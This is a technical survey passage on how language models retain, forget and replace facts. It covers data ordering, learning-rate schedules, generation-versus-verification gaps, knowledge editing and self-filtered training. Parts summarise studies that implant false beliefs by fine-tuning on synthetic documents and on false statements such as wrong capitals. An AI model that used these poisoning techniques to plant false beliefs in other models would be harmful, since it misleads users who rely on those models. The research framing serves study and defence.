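In the last example, the cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate to about 12% of its peak when the curated data began. The developers suspect that this was too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

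These studies measured loss or general benchmarks, but Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar effect with facts. They trained a model on facts about several groups of people, one group after another. When the learning rate became very small, the model could recall facts about the second-to-last group better than facts about the last.

The test on past batches is the useful one for trainers. After a small pilot run, they can measure the finished model's loss on its training data in the original order, then put the important facts where the loss is lowest. The pilot needs the same learning-rate schedule as the full run, scaled to its length. This method takes little compute, but it doesn't replace repeated exposure. Facts that appear only in a short late stage may not appear often enough for the model to generate them, so they should also appear earlier in training.

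### Training in date order

Some developers sort their data by date, so the newest facts come last. One reason is to build models trained on nothing written after a chosen date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), for example, describes models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters trained on web text in date order for economic research.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that training on data in date order would weaken a model's knowledge of facts it learned early, because it then trains on years of other data. Based on their continual-learning results, the model's ability to generate those facts should decline more than its ability to verify them, leaving a wider gap for older events. This is a conjecture, since they did not train any model in date order.

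*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) is the closest test. It trained models on invented biographies covering 2000 to 2024, in which people changed jobs. Models that saw the biographies in date order did well on the most recent years and poorly on earlier ones, and their performance rose and fell in the same way in every epoch. Models that saw the same biographies in shuffled order did well on every year.

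Writing the year in each biography did not solve the problem. Suppose Mara Quill works for one company until 2012 and another afterwards. While the model trains on text from 2010, her name alone is enough to predict her employer, so it has little reason to use the year. Zhao and Zhu measure how much the year helps as the conditional mutual information

$$\text{MI}(\text{employer};\ \text{year} \mid \text{name})$$

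which is how much the year reveals about the employer once the name is known. Over a short stretch of date-ordered data, it is close to zero. In shuffled data, both employers appear close together, and the model needs the year to tell which is right.

This only partly supports the conjecture. Each person appears in every year, so the models may have lost the old employers because newer ones replaced them. A basketball score from 2013 has no newer version, but models may still forget it. The experiments with separate groups of people are closer to that case. Zucchet and colleagues found that models forgot earlier groups much faster than they learned new ones. However, the training data switched between groups more abruptly than ordinary text changes, and neither study tested verification.

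One advantage of training in date order is that models needed 27–58% fewer steps to learn a changed or new fact. Zhao and Zhu kept much of this benefit by shuffling the older data and putting only the last few years in date order. A 110-million-parameter model trained on this mixture answered questions about both old and current facts well, and it needed 16–44% fewer steps for later updates than a model trained on fully shuffled data.

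Shuffling is the safer choice unless later updates are a priority or the model's knowledge must stop at a certain date. Labelling text with its date is still worthwhile in shuffled data. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that models trained with dates could learn from new data in one-thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch, without losing older knowledge. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides web text from 114 months for larger tests.

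### A sample schedule

The schedule below is for adding several thousand facts to an existing model and then continuing to train it on other data. Each test should measure generation, acceptance and rejection.

| Stage | Training data | When to test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Once, on the new facts and on a sample of older facts |
| Question practice | Questions and their documents, mixed, on subjects the model partly knows; about three passes | After each pass, on the older facts |
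| New facts | Varied statements in shuffled order, with about 1% general text | After every epoch, on new and older facts |
| Questions about the new facts | Questions the model can sometimes answer, mixed with the statements; some facts held back | After every epoch, with the held-back facts scored separately |
| Other data | Unrelated material, with replay of the new facts and important older ones | After 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, then at regular intervals |
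| Final stage | The most important facts again, before the learning rate gets too low, followed by general data | Just before the rate starts to fall, and at the end |

A trainer building a model from scratch can start with a warm-up on a subset of entities, and test every few hundred steps to see when the plateau ends.

The "other data" stage includes early tests because facts can disappear within a few hundred steps. A test at the end of the stage could miss the initial drop if the model partly recovers.

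If only generation falls, the trainer should increase the replay of those facts or lower the learning rate. If all three fall, the model may be losing the facts themselves, and it needs more exposure to them before training continues. If generation was high before the final stage but low after it, the trainer should check that stage's data first.

None of these studies tested the stages in combination, so a pilot with a few hundred invented facts should include a second run with the same data and number of exposures in fully shuffled order. If that run does equally well on both generation and verification, shuffled order is the better choice because it is simpler.

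## Replace outdated facts without leaving the old answer accepted

Training on unrelated data can make a model lose facts that are still correct. But when a fact changes, the trainer needs to get the model to drop the old answer.

In the last phase of their experiment with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer, then continued training models that had learned the original answers, at half the earlier learning rate. The models switched to generating the new answers and almost never produced the old ones again. In verification, however, they could still accept the old answer as well as the new one, which is the multi-verse state. Accuracy on the control questions barely changed, so it did not reveal this problem.

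Generation and verification can come apart in this way because answers compete in generation but not in verification. For a subject *x* and a relation *r*, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x, r) = 1$$

Training that raises the probability of the new answer has to lower the probability of others, and the old answer can fall the furthest because it starts with the highest probability. The verdicts $P(1 \mid x, r, y_{\text{old}})$ and $P(1 \mid x, r, y_{\text{new}})$ come from separate prompts, so raising one doesn't have to lower the other, and both can be close to one. To reject the old answer, the model has to infer that it no longer holds, because this is never stated in the updated data. Ordinary text often omits this too. For example, a report that a museum has appointed a new director may not mention the previous one.

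Some of this acceptance may be reasonable, because a substance can cure more than one disease. A model trained on two statements about what Hoibalbali cures could accept both without contradiction. A stricter test would use only relations that have one answer at a time, such as the capital of a country.

### How random wrong candidates hide the problem

Suppose that an updated model generates the new answer 95% of the time and accepts it 95% of the time. It also rejects random wrong answers 95% of the time, but rejects the old answer only 10% of the time. These numbers are invented. In a balanced test, its score depends on which wrong candidates the evaluator uses:

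| Wrong candidates | Rejected (%) | Verification accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers only | 95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Nine random answers for every old one | 86.5 | 0.91 | −4 |
| Old answers only | 10 | 0.525 | −42.5 |

A score of 0.525 is barely better than accepting everything. Mixing a few old answers into a random set hardly lowers the score, so the evaluator should report the rejection rate for old answers separately.

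The gap in the last row is negative because the model now generates the fact better than it verifies it. After an update, the trainer may therefore need to improve verification, whereas most of the remedies so far aim to improve generation.

Suppose Alice proposes the new answer and Bob the old one. If the two verdicts are independent, this model accepts both answers 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90) and accepts Alice's while rejecting Bob's only 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.10).

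### Neighbouring weeks on the Billboard chart

Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States, to look for the same problem in commercial models. Only one song holds each rank in a given week, so a model that accepts two has made a mistake.

In one test, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether a song held a given rank in a given week. Some of the wrong candidates were random songs from the top ten. Others had held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. Both models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often than the random ones. The difference was largest for songs one week away and shrank as the gap approached five weeks.

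In a logistic regression on 14,950 queries per model, using a song from a neighbouring week instead of a random song multiplied the odds of a correct rejection by about 0.58 for GPT 5.4 and 0.63 for Gemini 3 Flash, before any adjustment for the number of weeks. For example, if GPT 5.4 rejected 80% of random songs, it would reject about 70% of songs from neighbouring weeks.

The table gives the adjustments, which the regression adds to the log-odds of a correct rejection. A negative number means the model rejected the song less often.

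| When the song held the rank | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks earlier | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Three weeks earlier | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| One week earlier | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| One week later | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| Three weeks later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Five weeks later | 0.71 | 0.55 |

GPT 5.4 had more trouble with earlier songs than with later ones, as one would expect if old answers remain after an update. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with later songs as with earlier ones, which looks more like difficulty linking a song to an exact week.

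A rough memory of the chart could also explain both patterns. A song that was third last week is often second or fourth this week, so a model that remembers only approximate positions would find it harder to reject than most random songs. The Billboard results are therefore good evidence that models accept answers from nearby dates, but weaker evidence that updating is the cause.

### True-or-false answers that keep following the old fact

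In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a similar split with real capitals. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons afterward, the models preferred the false capital to the true one at least 95.8% of the time.

The researchers also asked true-or-false questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. They used the answers to seven such questions to pick one city out of eight. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but this procedure picked the false capital 2.8% of the time and the true one 88.4% of the time. Across all eight models, it picked the false capital 3–21% of the time.

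These figures exaggerate the split, because the procedure can correct one wrong answer out of seven. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements. The models had also probably been trained on far more than 1,000 sentences about Paris. Still, the experiment supports Davidson and colleagues' main finding that plain statements of a new answer can change which answer a model favours without changing its verdicts to match.

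### What knowledge-editing tests miss

*Knowledge editing* covers methods that change particular facts in a trained model without retraining it, often by altering a small set of weights. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the three original measures of success:

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the edited question.
- **Generalizability:** it also gives the new answer when the wording changes.
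- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

*CoME* (2025), an editing method that uses unlearning to avoid conflicts with outdated knowledge, has the same three criteria under slightly different names. A model in the multi-verse state could meet all three, because none tests whether the model rejects the old answer.

Later benchmarks use harder questions but still score generated answers. *MQuAKE* (2023) uses multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining the edited fact with others. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) tests facts that follow logically from the edit by comparing the model's answers with reference answers.

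In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also tested edited models with true-or-false questions. One of their edits changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Edited models could complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but did much worse when asked whether the full statement was true or false. This drop appeared with every editing method they tested. All nine methods also failed on negation, as the edited models still tended to answer "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

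The methods' objective suggests why. In simplified form, they look for a change Δ to some of the weights *W* that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\lVert (W + \Delta)\,k_i - m_i \right\rVert_2$$

where $k_i$ is the model's internal state at the subject's name and $m_i$ is a state that makes it produce the new answer. This tells the model when to produce "English" but never when to withhold it. The rewritten sentences in the updating experiment lack the same information.

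The true-or-false example tests only the new answer, so it does not show whether edited models also accept "French". A complete test would include both answers.

### Facts that were never true and facts that used to be

If a trainer is replacing an answer that was always false, the model should reject it whatever date the user asks about. If the answer was once true, the model should reject it for the present but accept it for the period when it was true.

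*History Matters* (2023) represents this by adding two dates to the fact triplet, $(s, r, o, t_s, t_u)$, meaning that the answer *o* was valid from $t_s$ to $t_u$. The right verdict on *o* at time *t* is then

$$v(o, t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_s \le t < t_u \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its test questions include "Who was the former president of the United States?" and one about who held the office in 2005, so a model that had erased every earlier president would fail them.

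Suppose Lena Dask ran the invented Orrin Museum until 2024, when Paul Ives took over. A model should answer yes to "Was Lena Dask the director in 2020?" and no to "Is Lena Dask the director as of 2026?" An evaluator who asks only "Is Lena Dask the director?" doesn't specify the date, and the verb-tense study of OLMo 2 suggests that a model may treat an earlier year as the present.

The updating experiment did not make this distinction, because its sentences had no dates. The capitals experiment concerned statements that were always false.

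### Stating that the old answer no longer holds

Training data could say that the old fact no longer holds as well as give the new one, as in "Lena Dask is no longer the director of the Orrin Museum. Paul Ives has held the post since 2024." Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and research on denials suggests it may not work as intended.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on generated documents that supported false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one experiment, they began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also identified the false parts.

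The warnings weakened the effect of training only when a claim blatantly contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. For more plausible claims, they made little or no difference, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Putting the warnings in training conversations instead of documents gave the same result.

This is likely because training still rewards the model for predicting the false text below the warning. When a user later asks about the subject, the model no longer sees the warning but still has the association. The only change that prevented this for every kind of claim was starting each training conversation with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the models no longer followed the claims. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

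A notice such as "This article is out of date" is therefore unlikely to stop a model from learning the article's contents. A denial inside the sentence might work better because the model is then trained to predict the denial itself. In the closest evidence, though, models that Liu and colleagues edited with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" still tended to answer "English". But they edited only selected weights, and this may handle negation worse than ordinary training does.

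Until someone tests in-sentence denials in ordinary training, the safest approach is to pair every denial with the new answer and to use denials in only some of the statements. The trainer should also check whether the model starts generating the old answer again, because each denial exposes the model to that answer once more.

### Dating the statements

Adding dates works well for facts that were once true, because "In 2020, the director was Lena Dask" and "As of 2026, the director is Paul Ives" do not conflict. Zhao and Zhu's experiment on job changes showed that the two statements should appear close together in training, so that training encourages the model to use the date.

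*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first trained models on text that included questions about the old facts, then used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. When the question named the period, the generation score for old facts rose from 0.782 to 0.954. Methods that edit the weights directly reached at most 0.303.

Standard preference training lowered the combined score for old and new facts to 0.738, below the score with no preference training, while the modified version scored 0.982. According to the paper, most of the answer pairs differed only in style, so the standard version lowered the probability of facts the model had just learned. A trainer who uses old answers as rejected examples should therefore check that the two answers in each pair differ in the fact and not only in style.

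*TiMoE* (2025) separates periods more strictly. It trains several smaller models, each on text from one period, and answers a question using only those whose data is no later than the date asked about. For a question about 2020, this excludes models trained on later text, but models from earlier periods can still support an answer that was already outdated in 2020.

None of these studies measured whether training on text that includes dates makes a model reject the old answer for the present but accept it for the past. The Billboard results suggest that including dates may not be enough, because the models confused neighbouring weeks even though chart positions usually appear with a date. Changes that are years apart may be easier to separate.

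### Training on true-or-false items

True-or-false items address the failure most directly, since they train the verdict itself. For a fact that was once true, four items make a balanced set:

| Training question | Answer |
|---|---|
| In 2020, was Lena Dask the director of the Orrin Museum? | True |
| As of 2026, is Lena Dask the director of the Orrin Museum? | False |
| In 2020, was Paul Ives the director of the Orrin Museum? | False |
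| As of 2026, is Paul Ives the director of the Orrin Museum? | True |

Each name and each date appears once with "True" and once with "False", so the model has to use both the name and the date to answer correctly. If the trainer used only the second item, the model could learn to always reject Lena Dask, even for 2020.

A claim that was always false needs a different set of items, because every item that links the false answer to the subject should be false. The set then needs a true item about something else that uses the same name, as with Ivo Castell and the bridges.

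No experiment has tested training items built from old answers. Such items may teach the model to reject only the old answers they contain, rather than outdated answers in general. Leaving some updated facts out of the items and testing the model on their old answers would show whether this has happened.

### Removing or rewriting old documents

Removing an outdated document works best before the model has trained on it. In the updating experiment, the researchers replaced every old sentence, but models could still accept the old answer because they had already learned it.

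Further training on other material does not reliably remove it either. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on data that excluded the affected countries. The number of prompts that produced the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not always the true-or-false ones. In one setup, where false statements had replaced the true ones in earlier training, the corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. But it answered "True" to about half of the true-or-false questions regardless of whether "True" was correct, and the procedure for picking a capital found the right one 10.8% of the time, when chance is 12.5%. A model with the same corrective training but no earlier training on false statements scored 88.4%.

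This differs from the multi-verse state because the model rarely favoured the false capital, and its verdicts had instead become uninformative. The damage was much smaller in another setup, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. Accuracy after correction there was 82.7%. Both results come from small experiments on always-false facts, but they are a reason to test verification after a correction even when generation looks fixed.

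Rewriting has to correct the whole statement, not just the answer. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on passages about bushfires in Australia, where police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. When the passages gave the correct number but wrongly described "arrests for arson", 58% of the models' responses contained the same error. None did when the passages described the charges accurately.

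The most encouraging evidence for rewriting comes from Slocum and colleagues' main experiments. They described a world in which the new claim was true, including background and consequences, and used that description to generate varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

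They then applied a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. For most kinds of claim, the classifier usually labelled the new claim true and the original fact false, unlike in a multi-verse state. The exceptions were claims that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge. However, the classifier does not test how the model would answer a yes-or-no question.

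The amount and variety of text may explain why this result differs from that of the updating experiment, which used ten short sentences per fact. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim less in indirect tasks. The plain statements about capitals had a similarly narrow effect.

The method is too expensive for large numbers of facts, since generating the documents cost about $80 per claim. Models usually learned the new claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for plausible claims, repeating a smaller set worked nearly as well. Training on so many documents about one subject also made models mention it in unrelated answers, though the web pages reduced this.

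### What remains untested

The table shows what the experiments measured for each option. Only two of the options have results on verdicts about the old answer.

| Option | Generation or preferred answer | True-or-false verdicts on the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old answer in every sentence and train again | New answer takes over | Old answer can stay accepted |
| Train on true statements after false ones | True answer preferred | Can fall to chance |
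| Deny the old answer within the sentence | Tested only with weight editing, where it failed | Not tested |
| Put a warning on the document | Claim usually absorbed anyway | Not tested |
| Date the statements | Improves answers about the right period | Not tested |
| Add true-or-false items about the old answer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Leave the subject out of later training | Old answer persists | Not tested |
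| Write many varied documents about the new answer | New answer takes over | Measured only from activations |

A trainer could use the grouped experiment proposed earlier for different forms of training text to compare the untested options, with invented facts that can have only one correct answer at a time. After the models learn the original answers, one group of facts would get plain statements of the new answer, and the other groups would get denials, dated statements, true-or-false items or a combination.

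The test for each fact needs an open question about the present and another about the past. For each date, it also needs yes-or-no questions about the new answer, the old answer and a random wrong answer. A method of replacing the fact works if the model generates and accepts the new answer for the present, rejects the old answer for the present, and still generates the old answer for the past if it was true then.

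## Use the model's own checks to select training data

Most of the remedies above need someone to supply the right answers. A model that verifies better than it generates could instead select its own training data by answering questions, discarding the answers it judges wrong and training on the rest. This would use some of its advantage in verification to improve its generation. Song and colleagues study this kind of self-improvement in general, but they found almost no gain from filtering answers to trivia questions.

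### The loop, step by step

1. **Sample.** Ask the model each question many times, with enough randomness to get different answers.
2. **Verify.** In a separate conversation, ask the model whether each answer is correct.
3. **Keep.** Discard the answers it rejects.
4. **Train.** Fine-tune the model on the questions with their remaining answers.
5. **Measure again.** Test generation, acceptance and rejection on labelled facts outside the training data, then repeat the loop with the new model.

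Suppose GPT 5.4 answers 1,000 questions with the average rates that Davidson and colleagues measured. It gets 45% of the answers right, accepts 82% of correct answers and rejects 64% of wrong ones. Of its 450 right answers, 369 pass the check, but so do 198 of its 550 wrong ones, so 35% of the training data is wrong. At GPT 5.4 Mini's rates (30%, 71% and 54%), 213 right answers and 322 wrong ones pass, so 60% is wrong. In general, with generation accuracy *g*, acceptance rate *A* and rejection rate *R*, the wrong share is

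$$w = \frac{(1-g)(1-R)}{gA + (1-g)(1-R)}$$

These figures are probably optimistic, because Davidson and colleagues made their wrong candidates by altering the true values. A model may find its own mistakes harder to reject, since the false association behind an answer can also lead the model to accept it. If GPT 5.4 rejected only 40% of its own mistakes, 47% of the training data would be wrong.

The averages also hide what happens to individual facts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability $p_t$ in round *t*, and training makes it reproduce the mix of answers that passed. If it accepts the right answer with probability *a* and its wrong answers with probability *ã*, then

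$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{a}{\tilde a}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

With GPT 5.4's average rates, *a* is 0.82 and *ã* is 0.36, so a right answer that starts at 20% rises to 36%, 56% and 75% over three rounds. But if the model accepts its most common wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 60% of the time, the right answer falls from 20% to 14%, 10% and 7%.

### Keeping answers on which both abilities agree

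Li and colleagues introduced this approach for generation and verification in their work on generator-validator consistency. In their trivia task, the model writes one correct and one misleading answer, then chooses between them. *Consistency fine-tuning* keeps only the cases where the model chooses the answer it had offered as correct. The model is then trained on both the written answers and the choice, so the training covers both generation and verification. In the next round, the fine-tuned model produces new data, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on it.

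Across six tasks, three rounds raised the average consistency of Alpaca-30B, an instruction-tuned model, from 65% to 94%. On trivia, though, most of the improvement was in agreement:

| Training | Consistency (%) | Verification accuracy (%) | Generation, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Self-training on all answers, no filter | 74.8 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Consistency fine-tuning, one round | 92.8 | 69.1 | 67.1 |
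| Consistency fine-tuning, three rounds | 96.4 | 69.6 | 67.5 |

Generation improved by 1.2 points, less than the 2.1 points from self-training without a filter. Verification improved by 4.2 points, so by these figures the gap widened slightly.

Li and colleagues suggest that when either generation or verification is much stronger than the other, the agreed answers mostly reflect the stronger ability, and only the weaker one learns from them. The trivia results fit this explanation. The model's verification accuracy of 65.4% on two-way choices corresponds to about 31% after correction for guessing, well below its generation accuracy of 66.3%. The method depends on the model verifying better than it generates, and it did not do so here. A fairer test for this purpose would use facts that the model can verify but seldom produces.

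Consistency can also keep rising while accuracy falls. In one arithmetic task, the model had to change a single number in an equation to reach a given total. Generation accuracy rose from 44% to 63% in the first round. By the third round, it had fallen to 48%, while consistency had risen from 82% to 97%. A trainer who monitored only consistency would have missed the decline.

### Aligning the two rankings

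*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the correlation, across many question-answer pairs, between how likely a model is to generate each answer and how strongly it favours "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. It uses many pairs because agreement on a model's top answer doesn't show how the model treats the alternatives.

Their main method trains verification to follow generation. It takes two pairs, *w* and *l*, where the model is more likely to generate the answer in *w*, and minimises

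$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\log P(\text{Yes} \mid v_w) - \log P(\text{Yes} \mid v_l)\right)$$

Here $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the two verification queries, and σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. To narrow the gap, a trainer needs the reverse version, which trains generation to follow verification.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The generation score is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer's first token, as a percentage, so it is 100 if that token always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.

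| Training | Correlation (×100) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 64.3 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 34.6 | 100 | 58.2 |
| Consistency fine-tuning on reference answers | 40.4 | 100 | 58.7 |
| RankAlign: verification follows generation | 65.4 | 0 | 52.8 |
| Reverse version: generation follows verification | 50.4 | 52.7 | 37.7 |

RankAlign produced the highest correlation, but the trained model rejected every correct answer. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training can lower all the scores without changing the loss. An evaluator could compensate by moving the acceptance threshold, but a user who asks a yes-or-no question can't.

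The reverse version made generation worse in all three models, including drops from 52.8 to 17.0 in Gemma-2-2B and from 47.3 to 20.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the generation probabilities may be better calibrated than the verdicts, in which case the verdicts are a poor guide for changing them. Fine-tuning on the reference answers improved generation in all three models, but it requires knowing the answers.

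The 100% acceptance rates don't necessarily show better verification either, because the TriviaQA test contained no wrong candidates. After consistency fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B accepted 99.9% of its own answers, up from 80.9%. Its generation score of 59.3 means the correct answer's first token ranked first for at most 59.3% of questions. Unless many of its other answers were alternative names for the correct one, the model accepted many wrong answers, which is strong affirmation bias.

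### Correcting for common and rare answers

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses another problem with comparing the two scores. A model should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as names for the same condition, but it can reasonably generate the more common name more often. An answer can therefore have a low generation probability because it is uncommon, even if the model accepts it as correct.

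Their method, FLORA, also asks the model for an *incorrect* answer and subtracts the two log-probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x, \text{asked for a correct answer}) - \log P(y \mid x, \text{asked for an incorrect answer})$$

This reasoning assumes an idealised speaker who never gives an answer that contradicts their beliefs. The probability that they give *y* as a correct answer is the probability that they believe *y* is correct, multiplied by the probability that they would then say it. The same holds for incorrect answers. If the probability of saying *y* is the same in both cases, it cancels, and *s* equals the log-odds that *y* is correct. Real models only approximate this speaker, and the researchers can't measure how closely.

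FLORA then trains the model so that *s* ranks answers to the same question in the same order as verification does. Besides these self-checks, it uses correctness labels where they are available, and drops labelled pairs that the verifier ranks in the wrong order.

Of its three tasks, naming a member of a category, such as a type of bird, was the closest to factual recall. The score was how often a correct answer outranked an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. For Gemma-2-9B, the correction raised this score from 67% to 81% without any training. Fine-tuning on labelled data raised it to 88%, RankAlign to 92% and FLORA to 92–93%. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from how answers were scored, and FLORA's advantage over RankAlign on this task was small.

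Verification accuracy didn't fall, an improvement on the earlier TriviaQA results. But Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed lists of answers and did not show that the model's single best answer improved. This matters because a better ranking helps a user with a factual question only if it changes the answer the model gives.

### Sharpening and its limits

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe what this kind of training can achieve in theory. They call it *sharpening*, because it concentrates a model's probability on the answers the model itself scores highest:

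$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\ r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the original model's score for answer *y* to question *x*. The score could be the model's verdict on the answer, but the proofs use the log-probability of the whole answer. Neither score would correct the earlier Volvo B58 error, because the model was more likely to generate the wrong maker than the right one and equally likely to accept either when judging.

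How many samples sharpening needs depends on the *coverage coefficient*

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where π is the original model and $y^*(x)$ is its highest-scoring answer. For a single question, the fraction is the average number of samples it takes to draw that answer once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method that learns only from samples and their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows in proportion to *C*. A few difficult questions can dominate this figure. If 99 questions have a best answer with a probability of 50% and one has a best answer with a probability of 0.01%, *C* is about 102, compared with 2 without the difficult question.

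If a model always picks the most likely next token, a probability above one half is enough for it to produce the best answer. In the earlier example, the right answer passes one half after two rounds.

As noted earlier, filtering cannot promote an answer that the model never samples. If the fact is not in the model's parameters at all, no amount of self-training can add it. The *data-processing inequality* states this formally. If *F* is the fact, θ the original parameters and θ′ the parameters after self-training on questions that do not contain the answer, then

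$$I(F; \theta') \le I(F; \theta)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Huang and colleagues show in theory that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can find high-scoring answers that ordinary sampling misses, if the scores have enough structure to infer which untested answers are promising. This could help recover stored facts, but it seems less likely to work for isolated ones, because knowing how a model scores one lottery number does little to predict how it scores another.

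Their experiments used maths, reasoning and multiple-choice questions, for which 50 samples almost always included a correct answer. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 samples raised its accuracy on competition maths by 19% relative to its original single answers. Correct samples can be much rarer in factual recall. For 56% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, none of the 1,000 samples was right.

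### How the gap changes over repeated rounds

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model what happens as the loop continues. They measure the uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, $U_s$, and of the answers it selects from several samples, $U_v$. Lower values are better, and the gap is $G = U_s - U_v$. They assume that both fall at a rate that depends on the gap:

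$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t} + \frac{b}{k}$$

where $G_0$ is the starting gap and the other letters are constants fitted to each model. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then levels off at *b/k*, which need not be zero. For two models with the same starting $U_s$, the one with the wider gap ends with better answers, because it had more to learn from its own selection.

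The curves fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty well on two maths datasets, and its accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on one and from 73% to 89% on the other. But the equations describe certainty, and a model can become more certain of a false fact. They also assume that ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones. A similar assumption may not hold for facts, because verification improved more than generation in Li and colleagues' trivia experiments, although they used a different method.

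### Reinforcement learning and external checks

Reinforcement learning can use a check as a reward instead of a filter. In GRPO, a common method, the model gives a group of answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. In simplified form, the weight on answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer is wrong and the check rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the check mistakenly accepts one, training reinforces that mistake.

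*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes FLIP, a check that infers the instruction from the response. Rewards from small language models using FLIP improved GRPO training on general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and maths. The paper suggests that FLIP works well because small models are particularly weak at judging answers directly.

However, inferring the question from a factual answer can show that the answer is relevant, but not that it is true. A reader can infer "What is the capital of France?" from "The capital of France is Lyon" as easily as from the correct sentence.

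A check against retrieved documents brings in information from outside the model. The trainer uses the question to search for documents, and a model compares each answer with the passages found. The trainer rewards an answer if the passages support it and gives no reward if they contradict it. If the passages do neither, the trainer leaves the question out. The search should not include the proposed answer, since that could favour pages that make the same mistake when the answer is wrong. The documents also have to be current, or the reward will reinforce an outdated answer.

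The checking model still has to read accurately, but it no longer has to remember the fact. Suppose such a check gave the right verdict on 95% of both correct and incorrect answers. About 28 of GPT 5.4's 550 wrong answers would pass, and wrong answers would make up 6% of the training data instead of 35%. One round of filtering would raise a right answer's probability from 20% to 83%. These figures are calculated from the assumed accuracy and are not experimental results.

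Answers from an outside source help only if they are better than the ones the model selects itself. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a larger model. Compared with self-improvement alone, this raised average accuracy on the harder of two maths datasets by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On the easier dataset, where both models had already nearly caught up with DeepSeek-V3, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Adding the outside answers early, late or evenly throughout training made little difference.

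### Which facts suit the method

Self-checking is most promising for facts that a model has stored but rarely produces, provided the model accepts the right answer more often than its own wrong ones. The table summarises what the calculations above imply for each kind of fact.

| State of the fact | Model's own check | Reliable external check |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Cannot add it | Can reinforce only a lucky guess |
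| Stored, but the right answer never appears | Nothing correct to keep | Nothing correct to keep |
| Sometimes produced; right answer accepted more readily | Should improve generation | Should improve generation faster |
| Sometimes produced; wrong answer accepted more readily | Reinforces the mistake | Should improve generation |
| Almost always produced | Little to gain | Little to gain |

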